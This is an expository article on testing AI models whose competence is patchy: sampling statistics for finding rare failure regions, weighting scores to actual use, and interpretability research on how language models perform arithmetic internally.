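# Choosing test items for AI models whose competence is patchy

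## Patchy competence and the terms used to describe it

People mostly judge an AI model by giving it test items, such as questions or puzzles, and using the number it gets right to estimate how well it would do on items nobody tried. This works well when the model's failures are spread evenly among its successes, because any fair sample then includes its share of them. It can go badly wrong when the model has *patchy competence*, meaning that it almost always succeeds on some classes of input and almost always fails on others, with no gradual change between them. If a sample contains nothing from a class the model fails on, the tester can't tell from the results that the class exists, so the tester has to think about which items to use as well as how many. Software engineers have faced the same problem with ordinary programs for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

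### The 15-puzzle experiment

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model to play the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols for the game, with one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. Each sentence lists the sixteen squares of the starting board, then names the tile that slides at each move, and ends with the full stop once the board is in order. An ordinary algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) only on the resulting sentences.

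The model played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 random boards. It solved two of the remaining four with different moves and failed on the other two. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because the puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training set contained about one in ten million of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move away from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. On a board that was already solved, where the correct answer is only a full stop, it also made a few moves and lost. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

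The 3,000 random boards did not reveal the problem because boards this close to solved hardly ever turn up in a shuffle. *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search* (Korf and Schultze, 2005) counts all the solvable boards by the number of moves they need. The most common distance is 53 moves, with about 784 billion boards. Only 3,418,020 of the 10,461,394,944,000 boards are within 20 moves of solved, which is about one in three million. A random test of 3,000 boards therefore has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing at least one of them. The million training boards probably contained none either, since the expected number is about a third of a board.

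The model fails when the opening board is nearly solved, but it can finish from a nearly solved position that it reaches during a game. Every solution passes through a board one move from the end, and the model makes that last move correctly whenever it solves a puzzle. In those games, the sixteen opening symbols describe a scrambled board, and the nearly solved position exists only as the result of the moves so far. Whether the model can finish an almost finished puzzle therefore depends on whether the test item presents the position as an opening or as the result of earlier moves.

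### Failure rates, regions and classes

For conventional software, *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines the failure rate as the share of all possible inputs on which a program fails. For an AI model it is more useful to let some inputs be likelier than others. The *failure rate*, written θ, is then the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing input $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability that the model fails on it, then

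$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

In Bhatia's results, θ on random boards is about 0.07% if failing means not solving the puzzle, and 0.13% if it means departing from the teacher's moves. For the same model, θ is 100% if boards are drawn only from the two he tried at the end. Even if the model failed on every board within 20 moves of solved, its failure rate on random boards would rise by only about 0.00003 percentage points.

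A failure rate means little without a stated distribution of inputs. The most important one in practice is the *operating distribution*, the mix of inputs that the model receives in actual use. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) distinguished tests that mimic this mix, which can justify confidence in daily performance, from tests with peculiar inputs, which are good for finding faults but don't represent ordinary use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars, between "operational" and "directed" testing. The puzzle model's operating distribution depends on how people use it. It may be shuffled boards, but if people used the model for help when they got stuck halfway through their own attempt, nearly finished boards would arrive far more often than once in three million.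 The 99.9% would then be a poor measure of how well the model serves them.

A *failure region* is a set of inputs that share some property and on which the model fails far more often than elsewhere. (Software testers often use the phrase for the set of all failing inputs, whether or not they have anything in common.) In ordinary programs, failing inputs tend to cluster. *VPP-ART* (2021), a paper on spreading test cases efficiently, cites five studies that found this. It also cites Chan and colleagues' classification of failure patterns into blocks, strips and isolated points, of which blocks and strips are more common. These shapes make sense when inputs are numbers, because it is obvious which inputs are close to each other. Sentences and puzzle boards have no obvious measure of closeness, so the tester has to specify which property the inputs in a region share.

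Describing where a model fails can be harder than it looks. The failures Bhatia reports might be on boards that are few moves from solved, or on boards where most tiles are already in place. He leans towards the second description, because shuffling leaves few tiles in place and the training data therefore contained almost no boards of that kind. A board can have most of its tiles in place and still need many moves, so testing such boards would help tell the two descriptions apart.

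Once a tester has a candidate property, they can sample by it. A *stratum* is a class of inputs that the tester defines before testing and samples separately, for instance by drawing 100 boards that are 0 to 20 moves from solved, 100 that are 21 to 40 moves away, and so on. A *slice* is a class that somebody identifies as weak from the test results. It matters whether the class is defined before or after testing. Hamlet and Taylor compared analysts who fit classes to a fault they already know to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow, a joke they borrowed from the cartoonist Walt Kelly.

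The ideal stratum is a *homogeneous class*, on which the model either succeeds every time or fails every time. One item is then enough to test the class, because any test case can represent all the others in it, as *PSALM* (2025) describes for software. But nobody can tell from outside whether a class is homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor observed that this kind of testing goes wrong when one point in a class passes and another later fails, and that testers can always blame the definition of the class afterwards. They advised sampling each class several times. This applies to the puzzle too, since two failures near the solved board don't establish that the model fails on all 3.4 million boards within 20 moves of it.

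### Smooth and patchy competence

Competence is *smooth* when similar inputs have similar failure rates. A tester who sees a model succeed on one item can expect it to succeed on similar items, and any decline in performance is gradual enough for a few well-spaced items to reveal the trend. People are used to this from judging one another. For example, they would expect someone who can unscramble a 53-move board to be able to make one move. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points out that one human skill often predicts similar skills, but that this inference fails in AI.

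With patchy competence, the inference holds inside each class but fails at its edge. A failure region by itself is a weaker finding. Mitchell describes work by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems (five of the kiwis "were a bit smaller than average") and found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse. Problems with an irrelevant detail were a failure region for those models, but doing substantially worse is not near-certain failure. The puzzle model comes closer. Bhatia reports near-perfect play where training data was plentiful and accuracy that "plummets" on easier boards, which could describe a cliff or a very steep slope.

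The same model can also look smooth or patchy depending on whether one measures similarity by its training data or by human ideas of difficulty. People see the one-move board as the easiest member of a familiar family, but its sixteen symbols in almost perfect numerical order resemble nothing in the training data of a network trained only on scrambled openings. Testers generally choose items by human ideas of difficulty, which is why the patchiness surprises them.

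Missing data isn't the only possible cause of patchy competence. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks to read a series of boards and predict the category of the next one. The right probabilities depend on a hidden switch, which some boards turn on, others turn off, and the rest leave alone. The networks' average error was below 0.0003 bits, less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. Yet on sequences that Tsiokos built to test their memory of the switch, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25 in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The correct predictions with the switch on and with it off are the same distance apart, so the worst errors were as large as if the network had mistaken the switch's position. The networks also misread the categories of individual boards,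 mostly near the cutoffs, where a small change to the board changes the right answer.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

People who call a model inconsistent may mean that its performance is uneven across tasks, that it has a failure region within one task, or that its output varies randomly between runs on the same input. These problems call for different tests, but people often confuse them.

Random variation is the easiest to check. Most language models choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from having drawn one set of questions instead of another equally good set, and relates the two through the law of total variance. For items that a model either passes or fails, with one run on each, the law reads

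$$\theta(1-\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)(1-f(x))] + \mathrm{Var}[f(x)],$$

where the first term on the right is prediction noise and the second is data noise. Take one model that fails on every input 10% of the time, and another that always fails on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest. Both have θ = 0.1 and a total variance of 0.09. For the first model all of it is prediction noise, and for the second all of it is data noise. A single run through a set of randomly drawn questions cannot tell them apart, whereas running every question ten times would do so almost at once.

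So the first thing to do with a surprising failure is to repeat it. Even on an input where a model fails half the time, ten failures in ten runs would come up by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. There is one trap. Bhatia always took the model's most probable move, and with that setting a rerun simply replays the same game, whether the model favoured its move by 51% or by 97%. In such cases the probabilities themselves are the thing to look at. (All of this concerns repeated answers from one finished model. Training a new model from a different *training seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, gives a different model, and its failures need checking afresh.)

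A failure that recurs when the item is repeated could still be isolated. To find out whether it belongs to a region, the tester writes new items that share the suspected property, along with matching items that lack it, and compares the model's results on the two groups. If the model fails on other nearly solved boards but solves scrambled ones, the failure belongs to a region. If it solves the other nearly solved boards too, either the first failure was isolated or the tester guessed the wrong property.

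One can detect unevenness across tasks only by comparing whole tasks. In an informal test, the screenwriter John August (2026) found that models then making breakthroughs in mathematics were terrible at jigsaw puzzles. Sampling within mathematics, however careful, would not have revealed this. The result also doesn't show that there are failure regions within jigsaw puzzles, since a model may be equally bad at all of them.

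The word "jagged" has helped to blur these distinctions. It entered the field in 2023, when a working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a field experiment with professional workers to describe a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard. (The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).) In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Jagged Intelligence*, applied the word to models that solved complex mathematics problems but wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, recounts that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. Bhatia and Tsiokos both use "jagged" for failures within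 a single task. It is clearer to keep *jaggedness* for unevenness across whole tasks or domains, and *patchy competence* for unevenness within them.

### The heuristics hypothesis

One proposed explanation for patchy competence is that what looks like a general ability is really a collection of many narrow heuristics. A *heuristic* here is a rule inside a model that responds to a limited pattern of inputs and makes certain answers more likely. Mitchell's essay describes a simple case from 2018, in which a network that classified skin lesions with high accuracy was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training pictures of malignant lesions. Under this hypothesis, many such rules together cover nearly all the inputs seen in training, but the model gives a confident wrong answer when an input fits none of the rules or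 triggers the wrong ones.

In the 15 puzzle, this would mean that the GPT has rules for many arrangements of misplaced tiles but none for a board that starts out solved. A fully general procedure (find a misplaced tile, move it home, stop when none are left) would have handled the solved board immediately, so the model evidently doesn't follow that procedure on every starting board. It might still have a fairly general method and fail only at reading the first sixteen symbols when they are unfamiliar. We can't tell from scores alone which explanation is right, so researchers have looked inside models for the rules themselves, and have found some for arithmetic.

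## What a random sample of test items can and cannot show

Scores support exact statements about how often a model fails, provided the tester draws each item independently from a stated distribution of inputs. They don't show which rules the model follows. The mathematics is the same as for testing a batch of light bulbs for defects, and it determines how many items the tester needs.

### The chance of missing a region

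Take a failure region with probability $p$, so that in the long run a fraction $p$ of draws land in it. A single draw misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A region that makes up 0.1% of the inputs therefore escapes a test of 1,000 items about 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs about 3,000 items. Only the product $pn$ matters, to a good approximation, so a region ten times rarer takes ten times as many items:

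| Region's share of inputs | Missed by 100 items | Missed by 1,000 items | Missed by 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These figures are for one region, and a model may have many. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), if there are $K$ equally likely types of item, $n$ random draws miss an average of $K(1-1/K)^n$ types. With 1,000 types, 1,000 draws miss about 368. With 3,000 draws, each type has about a 95% chance of appearing, but about 50 types are still missed.

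A tester can also hit a region without recognizing it, because one failure among 3,000 results looks like any stray error. To have a 95% chance of at least three failures from a region of 0.1%, the tester needs about 6,300 items, and somebody still has to notice what the three have in common.

### What a clean test establishes

The same formula works in reverse. If a model's failure rate is θ, it passes $n$ random items in a row with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives

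$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: no failures in $n$ tests puts the failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand clean results support a failure rate below 0.3%, and no lower. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, a clean run of 1,000 would come up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that this particular model has a 95% chance of being that good, which would also depend on what one believed about it beforehand.

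Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra tests than showing a much lower failure rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence only replaces the 3 with 4.6. Hamlet and Taylor therefore calculate that it takes 4.6 million successful tests to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million. They compare this with a more usual 100 tests, one from each of 100 classes of input, which could support only a failure rate below about 1 in 25.

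Measuring a low failure rate takes more draws than bounding it. With $n$ draws and a true rate of $\theta$, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million draws. With far fewer than $1/\theta$ draws, the estimate is usually exactly zero, which *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) calls useless. Even Bhatia's two unsolved boards in 3,000 are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.24%.

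Small samples also hide differences between models. Kim and colleagues measured the failure rates of two small language models on variants of one school arithmetic problem, using a search weighted towards failures and taking a majority vote over 16 answers for each variant. The rates were 0.0254% and 0.0614%, a 2.4-fold difference. On a test of 1,000 random variants, there is about a 42% chance that both models would get a perfect score.

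### Clustering and the average

On average, a random sample gives the correct accuracy for a patchy model, whether its failures are clustered or scattered. The expected share of failures in the sample is $\sum_x p(x)f(x)$, which is θ by definition. If one model fails on a single kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the total, and another fails on 0.1% of inputs that have nothing in common, each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being a failure for either model. The number of failures in a sample therefore follows the same binomial distribution for both. About nine in ten samples of 100 items will show a perfect score, and the others bring the average down to 99.9%.

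Random sampling is hard to beat for estimating averages. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared it with methods that pick a small, informative subset of a benchmark. One such method, tinyBenchmarks, did better than random sampling with only 10 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With 500 questions, both methods could reliably rank models two percentage points apart.

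The questions do need to be independent, though, and benchmark questions often aren't. If somebody writes 1,000 questions from 50 templates, and the model passes or fails whole templates, the test contains only 50 independent observations. If the model passes every question, the result then supports a failure rate below about 6%, not 0.3%. It also matters what the questions are a sample of. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Executive Gov describes the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar ones. The formulas above apply to generalized accuracy only if the questions resemble a random draw from that population.

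Patchiness can even make averages easier to estimate. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If the five runs always agree, one run per task gives the exact average. But the tester can't know whether they agree without running some tasks again, so the researchers use 220 outputs, from a limit of 1,100, for second runs and count the disagreements. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, this gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

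The average can't predict performance on a different mix of inputs, show where the model fails, or measure how well it handles rare cases with serious consequences. Clustering does harm when people use the average for these purposes.

### Carrying a score over to another mix

Divide the inputs into classes, and let $\theta_k$ be the failure rate in class $k$. If the class makes up a share $p_k$ of the test and $q_k$ of actual use, then

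$$\theta_{\text{test}} = \sum_k p_k\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{\text{use}} = \sum_k q_k\theta_k.$$

If a model fails on every item in a region that makes up 0.1% of the test mix and 20% of the use mix, and succeeds everywhere else, its accuracy is 99.9% on the test mix and 80% in use. A model that fails on 0.1% of the items in every class is 99.9% accurate on any mix of those classes. A random sample of test items accurately estimates both models' accuracy on the test mix, but only the second model keeps that accuracy when the mix changes.

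*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests how well language models detect money laundering, using a reduced data set that keeps all the illicit transactions but only some of the legitimate ones. It scores the models by F1, which combines the share of illicit transactions that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best F1 on one reduced set was 50.6%. Weighting the results to match the full data, where only 0.12% of transactions are illicit, lowered the best F1 to 0.2525%. Flagging every transaction would have scored 0.2460%. The models caught the same share of illicit transactions under either weighting, but the full data contains many more legitimate transactions, so false alarms far outnumbered correct ones.

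The reweighting also changed which model came top. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) had already shown that changing the weights of a benchmark's prompts could move some models by five places in the rankings.

The obvious remedy is to score each class separately and weight the scores by actual use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this, with weights estimated from usage logs. It also gives a reason to expect benchmarks that weight everything equally to understate the error users encounter. Users run into a gap in a model's abilities in proportion to the gap's size, just as someone who reaches a bus stop at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than a short one. If the gaps are randomly spaced, the expected error for users is twice the error measured by a benchmark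 that samples every gap equally.

Reweighting works only for classes the tester has named and sampled properly. In the 99.9% example, a random test of 1,000 items contains on average one item from the fatal region. A fifth of the corrected score would then depend on that one answer. In 37% of such tests, no item would come from the region, so there would be nothing to reweight.

### Locating failures and counting their cost

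An average score doesn't show where a model fails, and a random sample of test items yields few failures to study if the model is good. Kim and colleagues found concentrated failures by running models on every variant of each problem, roughly 100,000 per template. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, came when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one example, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. At the failure rates they measured on another problem, a thousand random variants would more often than not contain no failures, let alone enough to single out one fraction.

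Averages also weight failures by how often they happen, which is wrong when some do far more harm than others. Suppose a dangerous class makes up 0.1% of inputs, and a failure there does 1,000 units of harm, compared with 1 unit elsewhere. A model that fails on 0.1% of the inputs in every class has an expected harm of about 0.002 units per input. A model that fails on the whole dangerous class and nowhere else has the same accuracy, but its expected harm is 1 unit per input, about 500 times as much. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), a paper on gaps in data coverage, addresses this by weighting each class by the harm a failure would do. In its wearable-sensor example, walking has a weight of 0.2 and a fall has a weight of 1. But weights only help once the tester has some results from the dangerous class, and a random sample may contain none.

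### What smoothness would buy

So far each test item has counted only towards an average. If competence is smooth, an item also tells the tester something about its neighbours. Mathematicians write this assumption as a *Lipschitz condition*: the failure rates of two inputs differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them,

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x').$$

If $L$ is 0.01 and a model fails 2% of the time on some input, then it fails at most 7% of the time on any input within a distance of 5 from it.

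Bernard and colleagues calculate how much such an assumption helps. They consider a computationally demanding simulation that takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a score, with any score above a threshold counting as a failure. The score is smooth and $L$ is known. Testing the centre of a cube of inputs then fixes the score throughout the cube to within $L$ times half its side. If the score at the centre is further than that from the threshold, one test shows whether the whole cube succeeds or fails. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the cube into $2^d$ smaller ones and tests their centres, so most of the tests end up near the border between success and failure. When $d$ is at least 2, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the failure probability after $n$ tests shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many tests when $d$ is 2 and 1,024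 times as many when $d$ is 11. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions.

A patchy model breaks the condition at the edge of every patch, where the failure rate jumps from near 0 to near 1 between neighbouring points. To allow this, $L$ would have to be so large that a tested point gave no information about the points around it. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) softens the condition by measuring the share of random pairs that violate the bound, though it does this for the labels a learning program has to predict, not for failures. The same measure wouldn't help much with failure rates, because only about 0.2% of random pairs have one member inside a region containing 0.1% of the points and the other outside. A model could therefore count as almost perfectly smooth while failing on the entire region.

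The distance $d(x,x')$ is an even bigger difficulty. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recounts Rushby's comparison of programs with bridges. Engineers can load a bridge at a few critical points and infer how the rest of it will behave, because physical structures behave continuously, but a program may not treat similar inputs similarly. With a language model, nobody even knows which inputs are similar.

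To a person, for example, two wordings of a question are about as close as inputs can get. Yet *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 399 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly and found that it failed on at least one rewrite of 93 of them. For 92 of the 93, it succeeded on other rewrites. (Any rewrite that accidentally altered the question would inflate the count.)

Some researchers measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents its inputs. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) states its smoothness condition in terms of this distance. The Qwen results suggest that distances inside a model are more informative than distances as humans judge them. Given a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, a measure based on how the rewrite shifted the model's internal state identified the failed one 81% of the time, compared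 with 62% for a prediction from the type of rewrite alone. But a tester who sees only the model's answers can't compute this measure.

Some of the apparent unevenness in a model's performance comes from the grading. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) changed prompt formats in two small steps and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times, as it usually would if it varied smoothly. This happened about a third of the time, as it would if the three results were in random order. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) then traced much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work to graders that accepted only rigidly formatted answers. For Gemma-2.0, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 0.28 with such a grader and 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. A tester who sees near-identical items get different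 results should read the answers before attributing the difference to the model.

### Testing as species discovery

Even if performance doesn't vary smoothly across similar items, a tester can still learn something from how often each kind of item appears in the sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. Each test input is an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input is its species. The ecologist will never catch every species, but the rare ones caught are evidence of how many remain uncaught.

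The key formula goes back to I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among $n$ items, the probability that the next item will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one item from the sample. Its kind will be missing from the remaining items if and only if it was the only example of that kind. So $f_1/n$ is the share of items whose kind would be new to someone who had seen all the others.

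Suppose a bank collects 100 random questions from its chatbot's users. Forty are about balances, 30 about cards, 20 about transfers, 6 about mortgages, and the other 4 are each about something different. Because four kinds of question appear only once, about 4% of future questions should be of kinds that the sample doesn't contain. If the chatbot answered all 100 correctly, 4% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next question exposes a failure. This is because Böhme counts a failure as a separate species, or kind, so a first failure would be a kind that the sample doesn't contain.

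Böhme's main example is a *fuzzer*, a program that generates test inputs automatically. In 12 hours it fed 63.6 million inputs to a widely used image-reading library without causing a crash. The species here were routes through the library's code. 447 of them had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 routes had occurred exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million.

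The Good–Turing estimate sets only a weak limit on the crash rate. If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have put the crash rate at 12 hours below 5 in a hundred million, a limit about 150 times lower. The Good–Turing estimate is useful for showing how much of the program's behaviour the tests haven't reached, which matters more to someone worried about unknown patches.

It is only an estimate, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, its error is no more than

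$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the worst-case error is 16 percentage points. Typical errors are much smaller, but an $f_1$ of zero in 1,000 items doesn't prove that nothing is left to find.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If all questions in the bank count as one kind, $f_1/n$ is zero, and if every exact wording counts as its own kind, it will be close to 100%. Pal and colleagues sorted the same 1,533 five-second recordings from wearable sensors into 14 kinds by activity, then into 44 by adding the tilt of the sensor, and finally into 78 by adding intensity of movement. The estimated share of situations with too few examples rose as the kinds became finer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text by its form, so paraphrases of one idea can count as different kinds, and it therefore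 treats its estimates of novelty as upper bounds.

With ordinary software, a tool can record the path each input takes through the code, and testers can group inputs by path. A language model performs much the same sequence of multiplications for every question, so testers have to devise the categories themselves, and they won't sort questions by a property unless they suspect it matters.

Finally, the estimate covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. Böhme notes that his claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. Likewise, the bank's 4% would not apply to business customers if the bank later opened the chatbot to them. The estimate also includes only the failures that the tester recognizes, and a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognize than a crash.

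### Testing for confidence and testing for failures

The formulas for tests with no failures assume that items are drawn independently from the operating distribution, so they help with gaining confidence in a program but not with finding its failures, two goals that Hamlet and Taylor distinguished.

A single failure proves that a fault exists, however the tester chose the item, but a clean result on hand-picked items doesn't support any particular failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor criticized the common practice of hunting for failures by several methods, fixing whatever turns up, and declaring the software reliable when the methods find nothing more. They argued that once developers have fixed the faults that a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. The same applies to a model retrained on the items it failed. If it then passes them, the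 retraining worked on those items, but the model's failure rate in use could be almost anything.

They didn't recommend random testing for catastrophic failures so rare that they would first appear in actual use. In their view, the only way to find these is to construct classes of input designed to trigger them. They also proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program that testers have reason to doubt, such as a routine that has a history of failure or was written by the least experienced programmer. For a language model, the equivalent might be inputs that were scarce in its training data.

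When a company builds a test set from its own traffic, matching the real mix of requests still conflicts with covering many different kinds. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate platform where most requests come from a few templates. Uniform random sampling preserved the real mix but included many near-duplicates, while methods that prioritized diversity distorted the mix. A tester who needs both a realistic mix and variety can keep two separate sets, as long as their scores aren't averaged together.

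## How language models do arithmetic internally

Arithmetic is a good place to look for heuristics inside a model because general methods for adding and subtracting are well known and a researcher can list every small sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models have learned such a method or have memorized answers from their training data. They concluded that the models do neither, and rely instead on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make certain answers more likely. The study's data on failures, and later research on how models add, only partly support the further inference that a model will fail on problems its rules don't cover.

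### One subtraction, step by step

The researchers examined the internals of four freely available models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The test problems, such as "226 − 68 =", combined two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operators. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. The researchers used only numbers that are a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

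The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and neurons, which respond to patterns in the list at their own position and add to it. To find out which parts matter, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every part. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", but swapped in the stored output of a single part. If the swap made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that part was important to the calculation. The important parts together form a *circuit*.

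In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the model build up the answer. To check that this circuit of heads and neurons was nearly complete, researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with its average over all the arithmetic problems, which erases information about the specific problem. The circuit scored 0.96 for *faithfulness*, where 1 means that the correct answer scores as high relative to other answers as it does in the intact model, and 0 means that it scores only as high as when every component's output is averaged. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

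One of these neurons, in layer 24, responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It fires for 226 − 68, but it doesn't distinguish 158 from 157. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 are in the range and end in 8, and only 158 also leaves the right remainder. All three neurons therefore raise the score of 158, while at most two raise the score of any other number. The second and third neurons are invented, but the researchers found many that respond to digit patterns or remainders.

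Researchers drew up a list of rule types by looking at what activated the neurons: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, two equal numbers and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. A program then took the problems that activated each neuron most strongly and counted the neuron as matching a rule if the rule covered more than 60% of them. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator followed at least one rule. The standard is fairly lenient, since nearly 40% of a neuron's strongest responses could be to problems outside its rule.

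### What happens when a rule is removed

Matching a rule doesn't prove that a neuron contributes to the answer, so the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that the rule covered, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. For most rules, it fell less on other problems. The researchers also took individual problems and switched off neurons whose rules covered them, which lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

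The rules evidently matter, and each answer depends on several of them. Snapshots from Pythia's training suggest that the rules built up gradually and didn't replace an earlier method. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found the same types of neurons in three Llama-3 models and showed that the models use many of them for plain sums, Python code and word problems alike.

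Nikankin and colleagues cite research from the same year which found that OthelloGPT, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, also uses many heuristics. They note that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably, but that no arithmetic heuristic is likely to work for every result.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe much the same models as following a single method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several circles:

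$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles. Researchers call this method the Clock and first saw it in small networks trained only to find the remainder of a sum. In 36 + 59, for example, the numbers are at 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn on the circle with period 10. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position of 95.

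The evidence again comes from patching. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's internal state for a number with this nine-part description, the description had 86% of the real state's effect on the correct answer's score. Removing the helix did about as much harm as removing the entire state. However, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The description of the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, which may mean that Llama uses other methods too.

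The helix and the bag of heuristics could be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 will look like a rule for numbers ending in a certain digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's important neurons as functions of the helix, and the modelled neurons achieved about 75% of the originals' performance. Nikankin and colleagues, discussing earlier research on such periodic features, accept that models use them but consider them only part of the mechanism.

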